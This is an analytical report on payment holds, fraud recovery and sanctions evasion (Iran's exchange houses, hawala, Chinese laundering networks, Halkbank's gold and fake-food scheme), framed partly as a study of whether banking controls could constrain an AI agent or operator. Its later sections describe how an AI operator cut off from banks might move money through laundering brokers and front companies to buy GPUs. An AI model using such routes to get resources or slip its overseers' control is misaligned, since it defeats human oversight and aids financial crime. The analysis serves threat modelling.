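The FBI set up a Recovery Asset Team in February 2018 to run its Financial Fraud Kill Chain. A victim who discovers a fraudulent transfer first asks their own bank to recall it and requests a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if it returns money it should have kept. The victim then files an online complaint with the account details. Under the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, if the case meets the team's criteria, the team contacts a named person at the receiving bank and asks for a freeze. If the money has already moved to another bank, the team tries to freeze it there. For transfers abroad, it works with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and with foreign police.

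The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the results for 2025. The figures for attempted thefts abroad are the totals minus the domestic figures.

| Transfers | Incidents | Attempted | Frozen | Share frozen | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the US | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1.0 million |
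| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | $298,000 |

A 58% success rate is much better than Bangladesh Bank managed, but it covers only cases in which a recall had a chance. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, in over a million complaints. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, where there is often no receiving bank to ask for a freeze. Victims also may not recover all the frozen money, since several may have a claim on one account.

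The FBI tells victims that "time is of the essence", but it doesn't publish success rates by the number of hours elapsed. FinCEN has said that it recovers more when victims report within 24 hours, but that statement doesn't show how much more. Individual cases also vary a lot. In August 2025, a fraudster posing as home buyers' lawyers got the buyers to wire more than $449,000. The real lawyers couldn't reach the receiving bank, but the FBI's team did, and the full amount was still there. In account takeovers, by contrast, thieves may send 50 or more transfers to different accounts at once, so the team has to contact many banks.

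A freeze can also stop later payments. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received $1.3 million from a Missouri home buyer. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account, so it asked the sending bank to check the payment instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

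### Britain's extra 72 hours

British banks normally have until the end of the next business day to get a payment to the payee's bank, although most payments now arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, the sending bank has been able to hold some payments for up to 72 hours longer without permission from the police or a court. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds by the original deadline to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need more time to question the customer or someone else. It has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any resulting interest or charges.

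The rule targets authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks people into sending money themselves. Losses from this fraud rose by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, the most since 2021, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*. Computer Weekly reported that cases rose by 7%, to over 280,000. Losses from unauthorised fraud, in which the thief makes the payment, fell by 5% to £703.4 million, according to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association.

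The fraud totals don't show that the holds failed. Three weeks before the holds began, a regulator started requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this fraud on Britain's main instant payment system, as the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) explains. This gave banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments, but it also gave victims a stronger reason to report their losses and may have made some customers less careful. The comparison year, 2024, was also a good one, with cases down 20%, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025). And the totals count only money that left, so they omit frauds prevented when a bank held a payment and the customer cancelled it.

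### Singapore's power to overrule the payer

A hold gives the bank time to warn the customer, but some customers don't believe the warning. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) told Singapore's parliament about a 64-year-old woman who sent around S$400,000 (about US$310,000) over two years to a man she had met online. Her family and the police tried to convince her that he was a scammer, but neither the police nor her bank had the legal power to stop her.

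Since 1 July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has let police officers order banks to suspend a person's transfers, cash machine access and credit. The officer must have reason to believe that the person will give money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. The police treat these orders as a last resort. An order lasts up to 30 days and can be extended five times. It lapses after a maximum of 180 days, even if the person still intends to pay. The person can ask for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police.

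The police rarely issue restriction orders. They had issued 12 by mid-February 2026 (Shanmugam, 2026, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*). Of these, nine were still in force, two had run for the full 180 days, and the police had lifted one because the person was no longer at risk. By the end of June they had issued 18 in total, and they recorded 16,821 scams in the first half of the year.

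Singapore's bank holds affect far more people. Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks have monitored accounts holding at least S$50,000 for rapid withdrawals, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). If a transfer would bring the past day's withdrawals above half the balance, the bank holds it for 24 hours or rejects it, and does the same to later transfers. The bank releases a held payment automatically unless the customer cancels it. Some banks add other waiting periods. For example, DBS introduced a 12-hour wait for adding a payee or raising a transfer limit in March 2026, according to Mothership's *DBS to introduce 12-hour waiting time to increase transfer limits* (2026).

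Releasing a delayed payment automatically is a weakness if the victim still believes the scammer a day later. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% hadn't known they were being scammed. A delay would probably not have helped most of them without the FBI's phone call.

Losses in Singapore fell from S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913.1 million in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they were S$410.6 million, down 17.9% from S$500.2 million a year earlier, according to the force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

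Most of that second fall came from a 14.4% drop in the number of scam cases. The average loss per case dropped by only about 4%, from roughly S$25,500 to S$24,400. Payment holds mainly reduce how much each victim loses, although a hold that saves everything may keep a case out of the count altogether. Cases had also fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, before either the new law or the 24-hour holds. The holds protect large balances, so the evidence most favourable to them is the 24.5% fall in cases with losses of S$100,000 or more.

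Nobody can tell from the totals how much of the improvement came from delaying payments, because Singapore took other measures against scams at the same time. It introduced caning for scammers at the end of 2025, limited the number of SIM cards a person may have, and ordered Apple, Google and Meta to act against impersonation scams. The police also disrupted 52,200 scam websites in the first half of 2026, up from 30,200 a year before.

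Some scammers have switched to other ways of collecting money. The police describe victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches in person, and now train staff at banks and gold dealers to intervene. The 24-hour holds don't cover withdrawals at branches or cash machines. When a member of parliament asked about extending the police orders to cryptocurrency exchanges and e-wallets, Sun acknowledged the risk but chose to start with banks. Direct cryptocurrency losses fell by 43%, so the feared move to cryptocurrency isn't yet visible in the figures.

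### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction. It seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam until a video call appeared to show the finance chief and several colleagues. According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation based on existing recordings. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first message, after checking with head office.

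Thieves sent the Bangladesh Bank payment orders themselves, but at Arup an authorized employee logged in normally and meant to send the money. A stronger password, a fingerprint or a cryptographic signature would have confirmed that the right person was paying. If the bank had phoned to check, the employee would probably have said that everything was in order.

A bank could have stopped the Arup fraud by phoning somebody else, such as the real finance chief on a number it already had. Whom the bank calls may matter more than how long it waits. A 72-hour hold with no call would have saved only the payments Arup sent in the last three days before the discovery, while a call to a second person on the first day could have saved all of them.

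The bank would first have needed a reason to be suspicious. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million, which isn't remarkable for a large engineering firm. Britain's rule would allow a hold here, since the suspected fraudster is someone other than the payer. Singapore's 24-hour holds would not apply, because they cover only personal accounts, according to Rahmat Lim's *Banks launch enhanced safeguards to better protect accounts from scammers*. Businesses lack that protection, and Singapore's losses from business email compromise nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million, though with only 262 cases, a few large ones could explain the rise.

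### The cost of waiting

Suppose a bank holds a fraudulent payment of value V. The hold saves money only if someone discovers the fraud before it ends, which happens with probability q. It also saves only the part that a recall would not have recovered anyway. If r is the share a recall would have recovered, the average saving is

q(1 − r)V.

If r is 58%, the FBI's figure, and the chance of discovery is 30%, the hold saves an average of 12.6% of the payment. The FBI's figure covers only cases where a recall was feasible, so for most frauds r would be lower and the saving larger.

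Honest customers bear the cost of delayed payments. At 5% interest a year, a three-day delay costs 0.04% of the sum. A bank could hold about 300 honest payments for each fraudulent one of the same size before the lost interest exceeded the saving. But if a delay costs honest customers 1% of the sum on average, the limit falls to about 12 honest payments. The Fedwire gate considered earlier, which flagged 1% of transfers, would hold nearly 890 honest transfers for each fraudulent one.

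Some delays do much more harm than the lost interest suggests. Three days' interest on a £300,000 house purchase is about £123. But English buyers and sellers often move in chains, with several households relying on the same money arriving on the same day. If one payment is late, families further along may have their belongings in a removal van but no keys to their new home. The British rule makes the bank cover the buyer's interest and charges, but not other families' costs, such as a hotel. A late payroll can also leave hundreds of employees unable to pay their rent. Singapore reduces this problem by exempting business accounts, standing orders, regular direct debits and many bill payments.

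Delays tie up money that banks were counting on for their own payments that day. Holding 1% of each day's Fedwire value for three business days would leave about $138 billion waiting at any one time.

Banks also hold legitimate payments. Gan (2026), in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, said that a substantial number of flagged transactions prove legitimate, but gave no rate. One customer asked Singapore's banks to exempt transfers to people's own accounts at other banks. Ong-Ang and Chew (2025), in *Joint Association Of Banks In Singapore- Monetary Authority Of Singapore Response*, replied that scammers sometimes move money through a victim's other accounts first, and that a bank can't verify who owns an account at another bank.

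A full freeze is harsher than a delay. Ten of the first 12 people under Singapore's police orders had to ask for money for daily expenses, and the police approved their requests. Milder restrictions, such as a spending limit, would have required big changes to the banks' systems, and the government decided not to prioritize them. Freezing the receiving account can also hurt someone who isn't a criminal. In the Missouri case, the account's owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

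### When neither side objects

A hold would give an operator time to cancel a payment that an AI agent made without permission, if the bank's alert goes to a phone or inbox the agent doesn't control. Operators could also put money out of an agent's reach in advance. Singapore's banks offer Money Lock, a service that blocks digital transfers from part of a customer's savings. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers had locked nearly S$49 billion.

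Existing laws might not apply when an AI agent overspends with no human fraudster behind it. Britain's rule requires suspected fraud or dishonesty by "someone" other than the payer, and Singapore's law defines a scammer as a person, so a bank may find it hard to say who was dishonest.

If the operator wants the AI to make the payment, nobody will cancel it during the hold, since the supplier wants the money too. The delay still slows the operator down, and the effect is larger the more often they reuse the money. Suppose an operator rents servers, earns money from them and reinvests it every 30 days. A three-day hold lengthens each round by 10%, so a sum that would have doubled in 300 days takes 330. If the operator reinvests every day, the same hold turns a one-day round into a four-day one, and growth takes four times as long. But someone who trades that fast would probably keep the money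 inside a brokerage or cryptocurrency exchange, where bank holds don't apply. For a regular bill such as cloud computing, the operator can order the payment three days early.

A delay could achieve more if the reviewer had grounds to refuse the payment, and money-laundering law provides some even when no victim has complained. A British bank that suspects it is handling the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to proceed. The agency has seven working days to answer, and a refusal generally blocks the payment for another 31 days. Singapore's government has proposed letting police act before a scam takes place. *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026) describes orders that would let them disable an account for up to 60 days if they suspect that someone will use it for a scam.

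Both powers still depend on a suspected crime, so a bank has nothing to report when an AI earns money lawfully and spends it on servers with its operator's approval.

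## Iran after its banks lost SWIFT: exchange houses and hawala

Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT in 2012, got it back in 2016, and lost much of it again in 2018. US law has kept them out of the dollar system for even longer. Iranian companies still collect money for oil and pay foreign suppliers, mostly through currency dealers, front companies and brokers who keep accounts with one another. Some of that money passes through banks in New York.

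### Off, on and off again

In March 2012 the European Union banned companies such as SWIFT from carrying messages for Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. As a Belgian company, SWIFT had to obey. SWIFT (2012) announced the decision on a Thursday, and about 30 banks were due to go offline that Saturday at 4 p.m. GMT, according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012).

Iranian banks that lost access to SWIFT's messaging system kept any foreign balances that other sanctions hadn't frozen, and in principle they could still send payment orders by fax. But the receiving bank then had to check by hand that each order was genuine, and many banks already wanted to stop serving Iranian banks.

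The EU lifted the ban in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps required by an agreement to limit its nuclear programme (SWIFT, 2016). Reconnecting helped less than Iran had hoped, because a payment order is useful only if the receiving bank will act on it. American banks still couldn't clear dollars for Iran, and many large European banks avoided dealing with it. One of them, BNP Paribas, had agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Iran and other sanctioned countries. After 2022, some Russian banks that had kept their SWIFT access also found that other banks wouldn't act on their orders.

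The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and had restored its sanctions by November. SWIFT then suspended some Iranian banks, although EU law no longer required it to. This is hard to reconcile with SWIFT's published position that it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, can't arbitrarily choose which country's sanctions to follow, and must comply with EU rules.

### What the disconnection cost Iran

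People often say that Iran lost almost half of its oil export revenue and 30% of its foreign trade after the 2012 disconnection. But several other measures took effect at around the same time:

- A US law signed on the last day of 2011 threatened foreign banks with the loss of their US correspondent accounts if they handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. Countries could protect their banks by buying much less Iranian oil.
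- The EU stopped buying Iranian oil, and its ban took full effect on 1 July 2012. European insurers, which covered most of the world's tankers, had to stop covering Iranian cargoes.
- From February 2013, another US law kept most of Iran's oil money in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend it on little except local goods. (Iran got some of this money out of Turkey as gold.)

The US government estimated that Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2011 and 1.5 million in 2012. European customers had been buying around 600,000 barrels a day, and they would have stopped even if Iran's banks had kept SWIFT access. Other buyers had to worry about insurance and their own banks' access to dollars. Losing SWIFT must have made payments slower and more awkward, but the annual totals aren't enough to tell how much of the drop it caused.

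Later years are more informative because oil exports changed a lot while SWIFT access didn't. After the suspensions of November 2018, the United States let eight buyers keep purchasing Iranian oil until May 2019. When it withdrew that permission, exports fell to well under a million barrels a day. By 2024 they had recovered to roughly 1.5 million, nearly all of it going to China, even though the banks were still cut off from SWIFT. Finding a willing buyer seems to have mattered more than access to SWIFT.

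Iran paid for the recovery partly through lower prices. Small Chinese refineries have usually bought its oil for several dollars a barrel less than comparable crude. At a discount of $5 on a $75 barrel, Iran gives up 6.7% of the price, or about $2.7 billion a year on 1.5 million barrels a day. Some of this discount compensates the buyer for the risk of sanctions, so the full discount overstates the cost of using a different payment route. It also excludes losses from commissions, poor exchange rates and money that never reaches Iran.

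### Two brokers and a debt

Hawala is a way of sending value through brokers who pay out at each end and settle among themselves later. The standard account is *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in Money Laundering* (2013) by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF based the report partly on a survey of 33 countries.

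Suppose a builder in Dubai wants to send $1,000 to family in Lahore. The builder gives the money and a small fee to a local broker, who messages a partner broker in Lahore. The Lahore broker pays the family $1,000 worth of rupees from cash on hand. No money has crossed a border, but the Dubai broker now owes the Lahore broker $1,000.

A week later a merchant in Lahore wants to pay a supplier in Dubai $700. The merchant gives rupees to the Lahore broker, the Dubai broker pays the supplier, and the debt falls to $300.

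Over a month, the Dubai broker might take in $100,000 for Lahore and the Lahore broker $88,000 for Dubai. Customers have moved $188,000, but the brokers only have to settle the $12,000 difference. The Dubai broker can send goods worth $12,000 for the Lahore broker to sell, send cash with a courier, or make an ordinary bank transfer. If the Lahore broker owes $12,000 to someone in Mogadishu, the Dubai broker's network may be able to pay that debt instead.

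If the brokers use a bank, the bank sees only a $12,000 payment between two small businesses, not the builder, the merchant or the other $176,000. Net settlement systems are a poor place to check individual payments for the same reason.

Hawala usually costs a quarter to a half of what a bank would charge, according to some of the countries that FATF surveyed. The money arrives within hours, or a day or two at most, while a bank might take several days. But FATF warns that hawala is cheap only on particular routes, mainly to places that banks serve badly.

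The Lahore broker pays out before receiving anything, so each payment is in effect an unsecured loan to the Dubai broker. The Central Bank of the UAE mentions trust within a migrant community as one of hawala's features. FATF thinks reputation explains repayment better, because a broker who pays late quickly loses customers. Many brokers also keep detailed ledgers, despite hawala's paperless image.

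### Why large one-way sums return to banks

Netting works only if money flows in both directions. If customers send F dollars one way and R dollars the other, the share that the brokers have to settle by some other means is

|F − R| / (F + R).

In the example, that share is 6.4%. If one more customer asks the Dubai broker to send $10 million to Lahore, the share rises to 98%. The Lahore broker needs $10 million worth of rupees, a hundred times the usual monthly payout. The Dubai broker then has to get $10 million to Lahore in goods, cash or a bank transfer, which is what the customer wanted to avoid.

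The brokers could move the money in stages. If the Lahore broker will let the Dubai broker owe at most L, and settling a debt takes T days, they can move at most L every T days in one direction. With $500,000 of credit and weekly settlement, $10 million takes 20 weeks. Large networks have more credit and more partners, but they still have to settle the difference between what they send in each direction.

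FATF found that hawala brokers often settle with each other by bank wire when more money flows one way between two countries than the other. In some Belgian cases, brokers pooled money from many customers and sent it to a bank account in Dubai. Swedish agents typically sent the difference abroad in one lump sum through a Swedish bank, often monthly. Controls on bank transfers could catch these payments, but whoever applied them would have to judge the broker without knowing who the customers were.

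FATF (2026) reports that some brokers now settle balances with one another in stablecoins, which lets them pay a large one-way debt in minutes without a bank. The recipient still has to spend the tokens or find a buyer, and the issuer may be able to freeze them.

The 2026 report also describes networks that launder money as a commercial service, charging lower commissions than before. Some cases involved more than €500 million within a few months. The total amount moved this way is unclear. When FATF asked about unregulated brokers for its 2013 report, only 8 of 21 countries could provide any information on their scale, and estimates of the brokers' market share ranged from 10% to 50%.

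### Iran's exchange houses

An exchange house is a licensed currency dealer that also transfers money. Iran's exchange houses offer something like hawala to oil sellers and importers. An importer in Tehran pays an exchange house in rials, and a front company in Dubai or Hong Kong pays the foreign supplier. The front company can get this money from a foreign oil buyer, and the exchange house can pay the oil seller in Iran with the importer's rials. Iran's exports and imports therefore provide much of the two-way flow that netting requires.

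According to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Two Dozen Iranian Exchange Houses and Front Companies* (2026), the US Treasury believes Iran's central bank oversees the system. Affiliates of Iranian banks, known as "rahbar companies", manage networks for clients inside Iran. They and the exchange houses work through thousands of front companies.

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) analysed suspicious payments that US banks had reported for 2024. It counted only payments of at least $500,000 that it could link to Iran. There were 2,027 of these, worth about $9 billion, and all passed through correspondent accounts at US banks. The table shows the kinds of company involved. Its rows overlap because a payment from an oil company to a shell company, for example, counts in both.

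| Type of company | Sum in 2024 | Share of total | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5 billion | 56% | Passing money on and hiding its owner |
| Oil companies | $4 billion | 44% | Buying and selling Iranian oil |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% | Carrying the oil |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% | Giving Iran access to foreign markets |
| Technology buyers | $413 million | 5% | Buying goods under export controls |

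Companies in the United Arab Emirates took part in payments making up 71% of the total value, companies in Hong Kong 53% and companies in Singapore 24%. In the typical payment, a Hong Kong shell company used an account at a bank in mainland China to pay a shell company in Dubai.

The US government had closed the last general exemption for indirect Iranian payments in 2008, so American banks should have refused these transfers. But a New York bank handling one would have seen a trading company in Hong Kong paying another in Dubai, and neither was necessarily on a sanctions list. FinCEN describes a Hong Kong oil company that sent nearly $300 million to a likely shell company between February and August 2024, before the Treasury sanctioned the sender.

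The payments also didn't stand out by size. They averaged $4.4 million, slightly less than the average Fedwire transfer, and there were only about eight per working day. Even if all of them had gone over Fedwire, a gate that held a random 1% of transfers would have stopped about one Iranian payment every two and a half weeks.

The technology buyers most closely resemble an AI operator who wants restricted hardware. They received most of their money from Hong Kong shell companies and spent almost all of it at electronics and technology firms. $413 million would buy between 10,000 and 16,500 data-centre GPUs at $25,000 to $40,000 each.

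FinCEN's $9 billion figure is rough because suspicious activity reports can include attempted payments and lawful business, and the same dollars can be counted more than once as they move between companies. The total also leaves out payments that no bank found suspicious or that did not pass through an American bank. The US government estimates that Iran's oil revenue was about $53 billion in 2023, but Iran-linked oil companies in FinCEN's data received only about $1.2 billion from oil companies with no apparent link to Iran, so Iran probably collected most of its oil money in other currencies. It still did billions of dollars of business in US currency despite the risk, presumably because many suppliers and banks preferred dollars.

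### Did more pressure reduce the flow?

In February 2025 the Trump administration announced a "maximum pressure" campaign against Iran, and that June FinCEN sent American banks a list of warning signs. Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026) reports that FinCEN's next analysis found about $14.7 billion of suspected Iranian shadow banking between January 2025 and August 2026. That averages about $735 million a month, compared with $750 million a month in 2024.

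The flow may still have fallen, since banks that knew what to look for could have reported a larger share of it. But these figures don't show a collapse, and FinCEN found that the network's methods had changed little.

The busiest route, from banks in mainland China to banks in the UAE, carried about $2.6 billion. Transfers from Singapore and Britain to the UAE added about $1.9 billion. Closing all three routes would have affected only 31% of the suspected total, even if none of the money had moved to other routes.

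Sanctioning individual companies also has a limited effect because they are cheap to replace. In 2024, 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity, an average of about $51 million each. Even at $50,000 per company, the price of the expensive identity in the earlier payment cap example, replacing all 166 would cost $8.3 million, less than 0.1% of the money they moved. In November 2026 the Treasury sanctioned only two dozen of the several thousand exchange houses and front companies, including some in the UAE, Turkey and Hong Kong (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks*).

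Banks are harder to replace and have more to lose. The Treasury estimates that Banque Misr UAE, the local arm of an Egyptian bank, handled about $1.8 billion for 103 suspected companies between January 2024 and June 2026. U.S. Treasury's *Iran's Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* announced a proposed rule that would bar American banks from giving Banque Misr UAE a correspondent account and require them to take reasonable steps to reject payments involving it that arrive through other foreign banks.

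$1.8 billion is roughly 8% of the suspected total over those 30 months. Removing one bank would therefore leave most of the network intact, and its customers could apply to other banks. The main effect would probably be on other banks in Dubai, which might drop a few trading companies with no website rather than risk losing their dollar business. Secondary sanctions work this way, by threatening foreign banks or firms that deal with a sanctioned party. They can also hurt honest trading companies that look similar to the suspected ones.

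### The price of relying on front companies

Figures for the commissions Iranian clients pay are harder to find than figures for volume, and commissions may not be the largest expense. Newsroom America reports that the Treasury claims the people running the networks have increasingly failed to bring export earnings home and have enriched themselves by stealing from the state. FinCEN quotes an earlier Treasury statement that Iranian whistleblowers had described officials embezzling billions of dollars.

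Theft is a natural risk of moving money this way, although the Treasury has an obvious interest in making the system look corrupt. The front company in Dubai has to look independent of Iran, so its Iranian client can't easily prove in court that the money in the company's account belongs to someone else. If a network moved $9 billion in a year, losing 5% of it to theft would cost $450 million.

### Chinese networks and opposite needs

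Moving money outside the banking system can become cheap when two groups of customers have opposite needs, as with Chinese money-laundering networks. Mexican drug cartels have dollar cash in the United States, but Mexico restricts deposits of dollar cash at its banks. Some people in China want dollars abroad, but China generally limits each person to $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Money Laundering News' *How Chinese Money Laundering Networks Are Powering Mexican Cartels* (2025) attributes the alliance between cartels and Chinese brokers to these two sets of rules.

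A broker can sell the cartel's dollars to a Chinese customer, who pays in yuan inside China. The broker then uses the yuan to get pesos for the cartel, for example through trade between China and Mexico. The dollars stay in the United States and the yuan stay in China, so no bank handles a transfer from the cartel to Mexico.

US investigators have reported that brokers charge cartels commissions of only 1% or 2%, much less than cartels used to pay other launderers. Brokers can afford this because they also charge the buyer of the dollars. A broker who charges the cartel 1% and the Chinese customer 5% earns $6,000 on each $100,000. The cost of substitution therefore depends partly on demand for the other side of the trade.

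American banks filed 137,153 reports on Chinese money laundering networks between 2020 and 2024, covering about $312 billion of suspicious transactions, according to Independent Banker's *FinCEN issues advisory on Chinese money laundering networks*. Fedwire moves that much in about an hour and a half. The yearly average was around $62 billion, seven times FinCEN's figure for Iran, though the two analyses may not have filtered reports equally strictly.

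These reports exist because much of the money ends up in American bank accounts. The matching avoids an international transfer, but someone still wants to use the dollars to pay tuition or buy a house. A bank can question a student or a waiter who deposits hundreds of thousands of dollars, if it notices in time. FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement* describes more than 500 further reports that banks filed after an August 2025 advisory. These covered $7.1 billion in transactions, some dating from December 2018.

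### Could a newcomer use these networks?

The table compares the suspected flows. These are reports and estimates of suspicious activity, so they give only a rough idea of capacity.

| Network | Period | Total | Average a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian networks | 2024 | $9 billion | $750 million |
| Iranian networks | January 2025 to August 2026 | $14.7 billion | $735 million |
| Banque Misr UAE's suspected customers | January 2024 to June 2026 | $1.8 billion | $60 million |
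| Chinese networks | 2020 to 2024 | $312 billion | $5.2 billion |

The larger networks could handle $5 million, or even $50 million, for an AI operator who had lost access to banks. One likely shell company in Dubai received more than $400 million from three Hong Kong companies in six months. The operator would have more trouble getting a network to move the money and hand it over at the other end.

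Iran had a central bank to oversee its network, oil to sell, and exchange houses already in business. It can also punish people who steal from it if they or their families are in Iran. A cartel can deter theft by threatening violence, and a migrant worker can do so by telling everyone at home that a broker didn't pay. A newcomer has none of these advantages, but it can still use an existing network as a customer. FATF noted in 2013 that criminal networks handle large payments between people who don't share a culture or a region, and commercial launderers have good reason to accept strangers who pay.

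But low commissions make cheating tempting. A broker who charges 2% earns $100,000 for moving $5 million, so stealing that transfer is worth as much as the commission on 50 like it. An established customer can punish theft by telling others or taking its business elsewhere. A stranger who can't go to the police has much less leverage, and an AI system acting without its operator has no legal standing either.

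The newcomer could limit the risk by sending $100,000 at a time and waiting for each payment to arrive. If each round takes two days, sending $5 million takes 100 days. A dishonest broker could still deliver the first few payments and keep a later one, but the newcomer would lose $100,000, or 2% of the total. The newcomer could send larger sums as the broker proved reliable, which would shorten the delay.

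The seller also has to accept the money. A cloud provider that receives a payment from an unknown trading company in Dubai may ask who the customer is, and a server manufacturer may have to check export rules. Iran dealt with this by buying through companies in places such as Oman and Hong Kong. An AI operator would need similar intermediaries, and each one could keep the money or the servers.

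## Halkbank and trade-based laundering

Iran also moved money by buying goods, or pretending to buy them. Halkbank, which is mostly owned by the Turkish government, was the only bank that held Turkey's payments to Iran's national oil company. By 2012 billions of dollars had piled up there, because US sanctions made it hard for Iran to bring the money home or spend it in other countries.

The U.S. Department of Justice's 2019 *Superseding Indictment* of Halkbank alleged that the bank helped Iran get out about $20 billion of restricted money between 2012 and 2016, and that at least $1 billion of it passed through American banks that didn't know it was Iran's. Halkbank never stood trial, so these remain allegations against the bank, but a New York jury convicted one of its senior executives, Mehmet Hakan Atilla, over the same scheme.

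### Turning oil money into gold

In March 2012 Reza Zarrab, a Turkish-Iranian trader who owned money-transfer businesses, proposed taking the money out as gold. Halkbank would move Iran's oil money through another Iranian bank's account to companies Zarrab controlled, which would buy gold in Turkey and send it to Dubai. Zarrab's people would sell it there for dollars, euros and other currencies, and front companies could then pay Iran's foreign bills. According to Courthouse News, Zarrab drew the jury a diagram of at least ten transactions at Atilla's trial and said the gold never went to Iran.

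Halkbank's chief executive, Suleyman Aslan, worried at first that Zarrab was too well known in Turkey. Zarrab went to the economy minister, who agreed to help in return for half the profits. By 20 June a Halkbank manager was writing to colleagues that the volume of gold had reached "remarkable dimensions".

The scheme also showed up in Turkey's published trade figures. Reported gold exports to Iran rose from about $55 million in 2011 to $6.5 billion in 2012, and those to the UAE rose from $280 million to $4.6 billion. Prosecutors attributed the vast majority of the increase to Zarrab. The 2012 exports to the two countries totaled $11.1 billion, or about 200 tonnes of gold at that year's prices.

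The gold went to Dubai throughout, but the destination on the customs papers changed whenever the sanctions did:

| Date | Change in US sanctions | What Halkbank and Zarrab did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | The Treasury may punish anyone who helps Iran's government buy gold | From August, the papers gave Dubai as the destination, not Iran |
| February 2013 | Iran's oil money in Turkey may pay only for trade between the two countries | The papers said the gold was going to Iran through Dubai |
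| July 2013 | The restrictions now cover gold for anyone in Iran | Atilla told the Treasury the trade had stopped, but it went on until at least October |

The threat of losing its American correspondent accounts did influence Halkbank. In October 2012 Iranian oil officials asked the bank to make their foreign payments directly, which would have been simpler. Aslan and Atilla refused and told them to keep using Zarrab, whose companies hid the bank's part in the scheme.

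### Food that never shipped

US sanctions had an exception for food and medicine. In March 2013, with the stricter gold rules approaching, Aslan told Zarrab to switch from gold to food, although Zarrab had never traded food through the bank. Zarrab's companies would claim to be selling food to Iran from Dubai, and Halkbank would pay them out of Iran's oil money. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that nobody bought or shipped any food.

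A real shipment comes with a bill of lading, a receipt from the carrier listing the cargo. Atilla pointed out that outsiders could trace these bills, so the bank agreed not to ask for them. Zarrab later claimed to be using small wooden boats whose operators didn't issue traceable bills.

In a tapped phone call in July 2013, Atilla warned Zarrab that the documents listed 140,000 to 150,000 tons of cargo on vessels that could carry only 5,000. Zarrab told Aslan that the mistake came from trying to move too much money at once. Food is a poor cover for large payments because it is cheap for its weight. At $300 a tonne, 150,000 tonnes of wheat would justify a payment of $45 million, while about one tonne of gold could have justified the same payment.

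Comparing the cargo listed on shipping documents with the size of the ship is a good way to detect fraud. Atilla made this comparison, but he did it to help Zarrab correct the forgeries.

### How the scheme came to light

The US Treasury suspected Halkbank early on. In March 2012 Atilla and Aslan assured Treasury officials in Washington that the bank wasn't letting Iran use its oil money to buy gold, according to trial testimony in the *Decision & Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In February 2013 Adam Szubin, who ran the Treasury's sanctions office, took Atilla aside in Turkey and told him that no other bank worried the office as much.

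The best evidence came from a Turkish corruption investigation. In December 2013 police arrested Zarrab and Aslan, and found cash worth millions of dollars in shoeboxes at Aslan's home and a diagram of the food scheme in his office. But Zarrab used bribes to get them both out of prison by February 2014, and got the case dismissed that October. The US indictment alleges that Halkbank then restarted the food scheme on the orders of Turkey's prime minister and his associates. The only change was that Zarrab now also supplied forged inspection certificates.

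The scheme ended in March 2016, when American agents arrested Zarrab in Miami. He was on the way to Disney World with his family, according to ABC News' *Gold trader gets time served in Iran sanctions case* (2026). The scheme had survived a public scandal, several warnings from the Treasury and the screening at American banks, and it stopped because its organiser travelled to the United States.

### The bank's defence

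Halkbank has always denied wrongdoing. In 2017 it said all its transactions had complied with national and international rules, Daily Sabah (2017) reported. When prosecutors charged the bank two years later, it called the case legal overreach and retaliation for a Turkish military operation in Syria, according to Bianet's *Halkbank to Exert 'All Legitimate Rights' Against 'Overreaching' US Charges*. In court it argued that a state-owned bank is immune from prosecution and that American law didn't apply to what it had done in Turkey.

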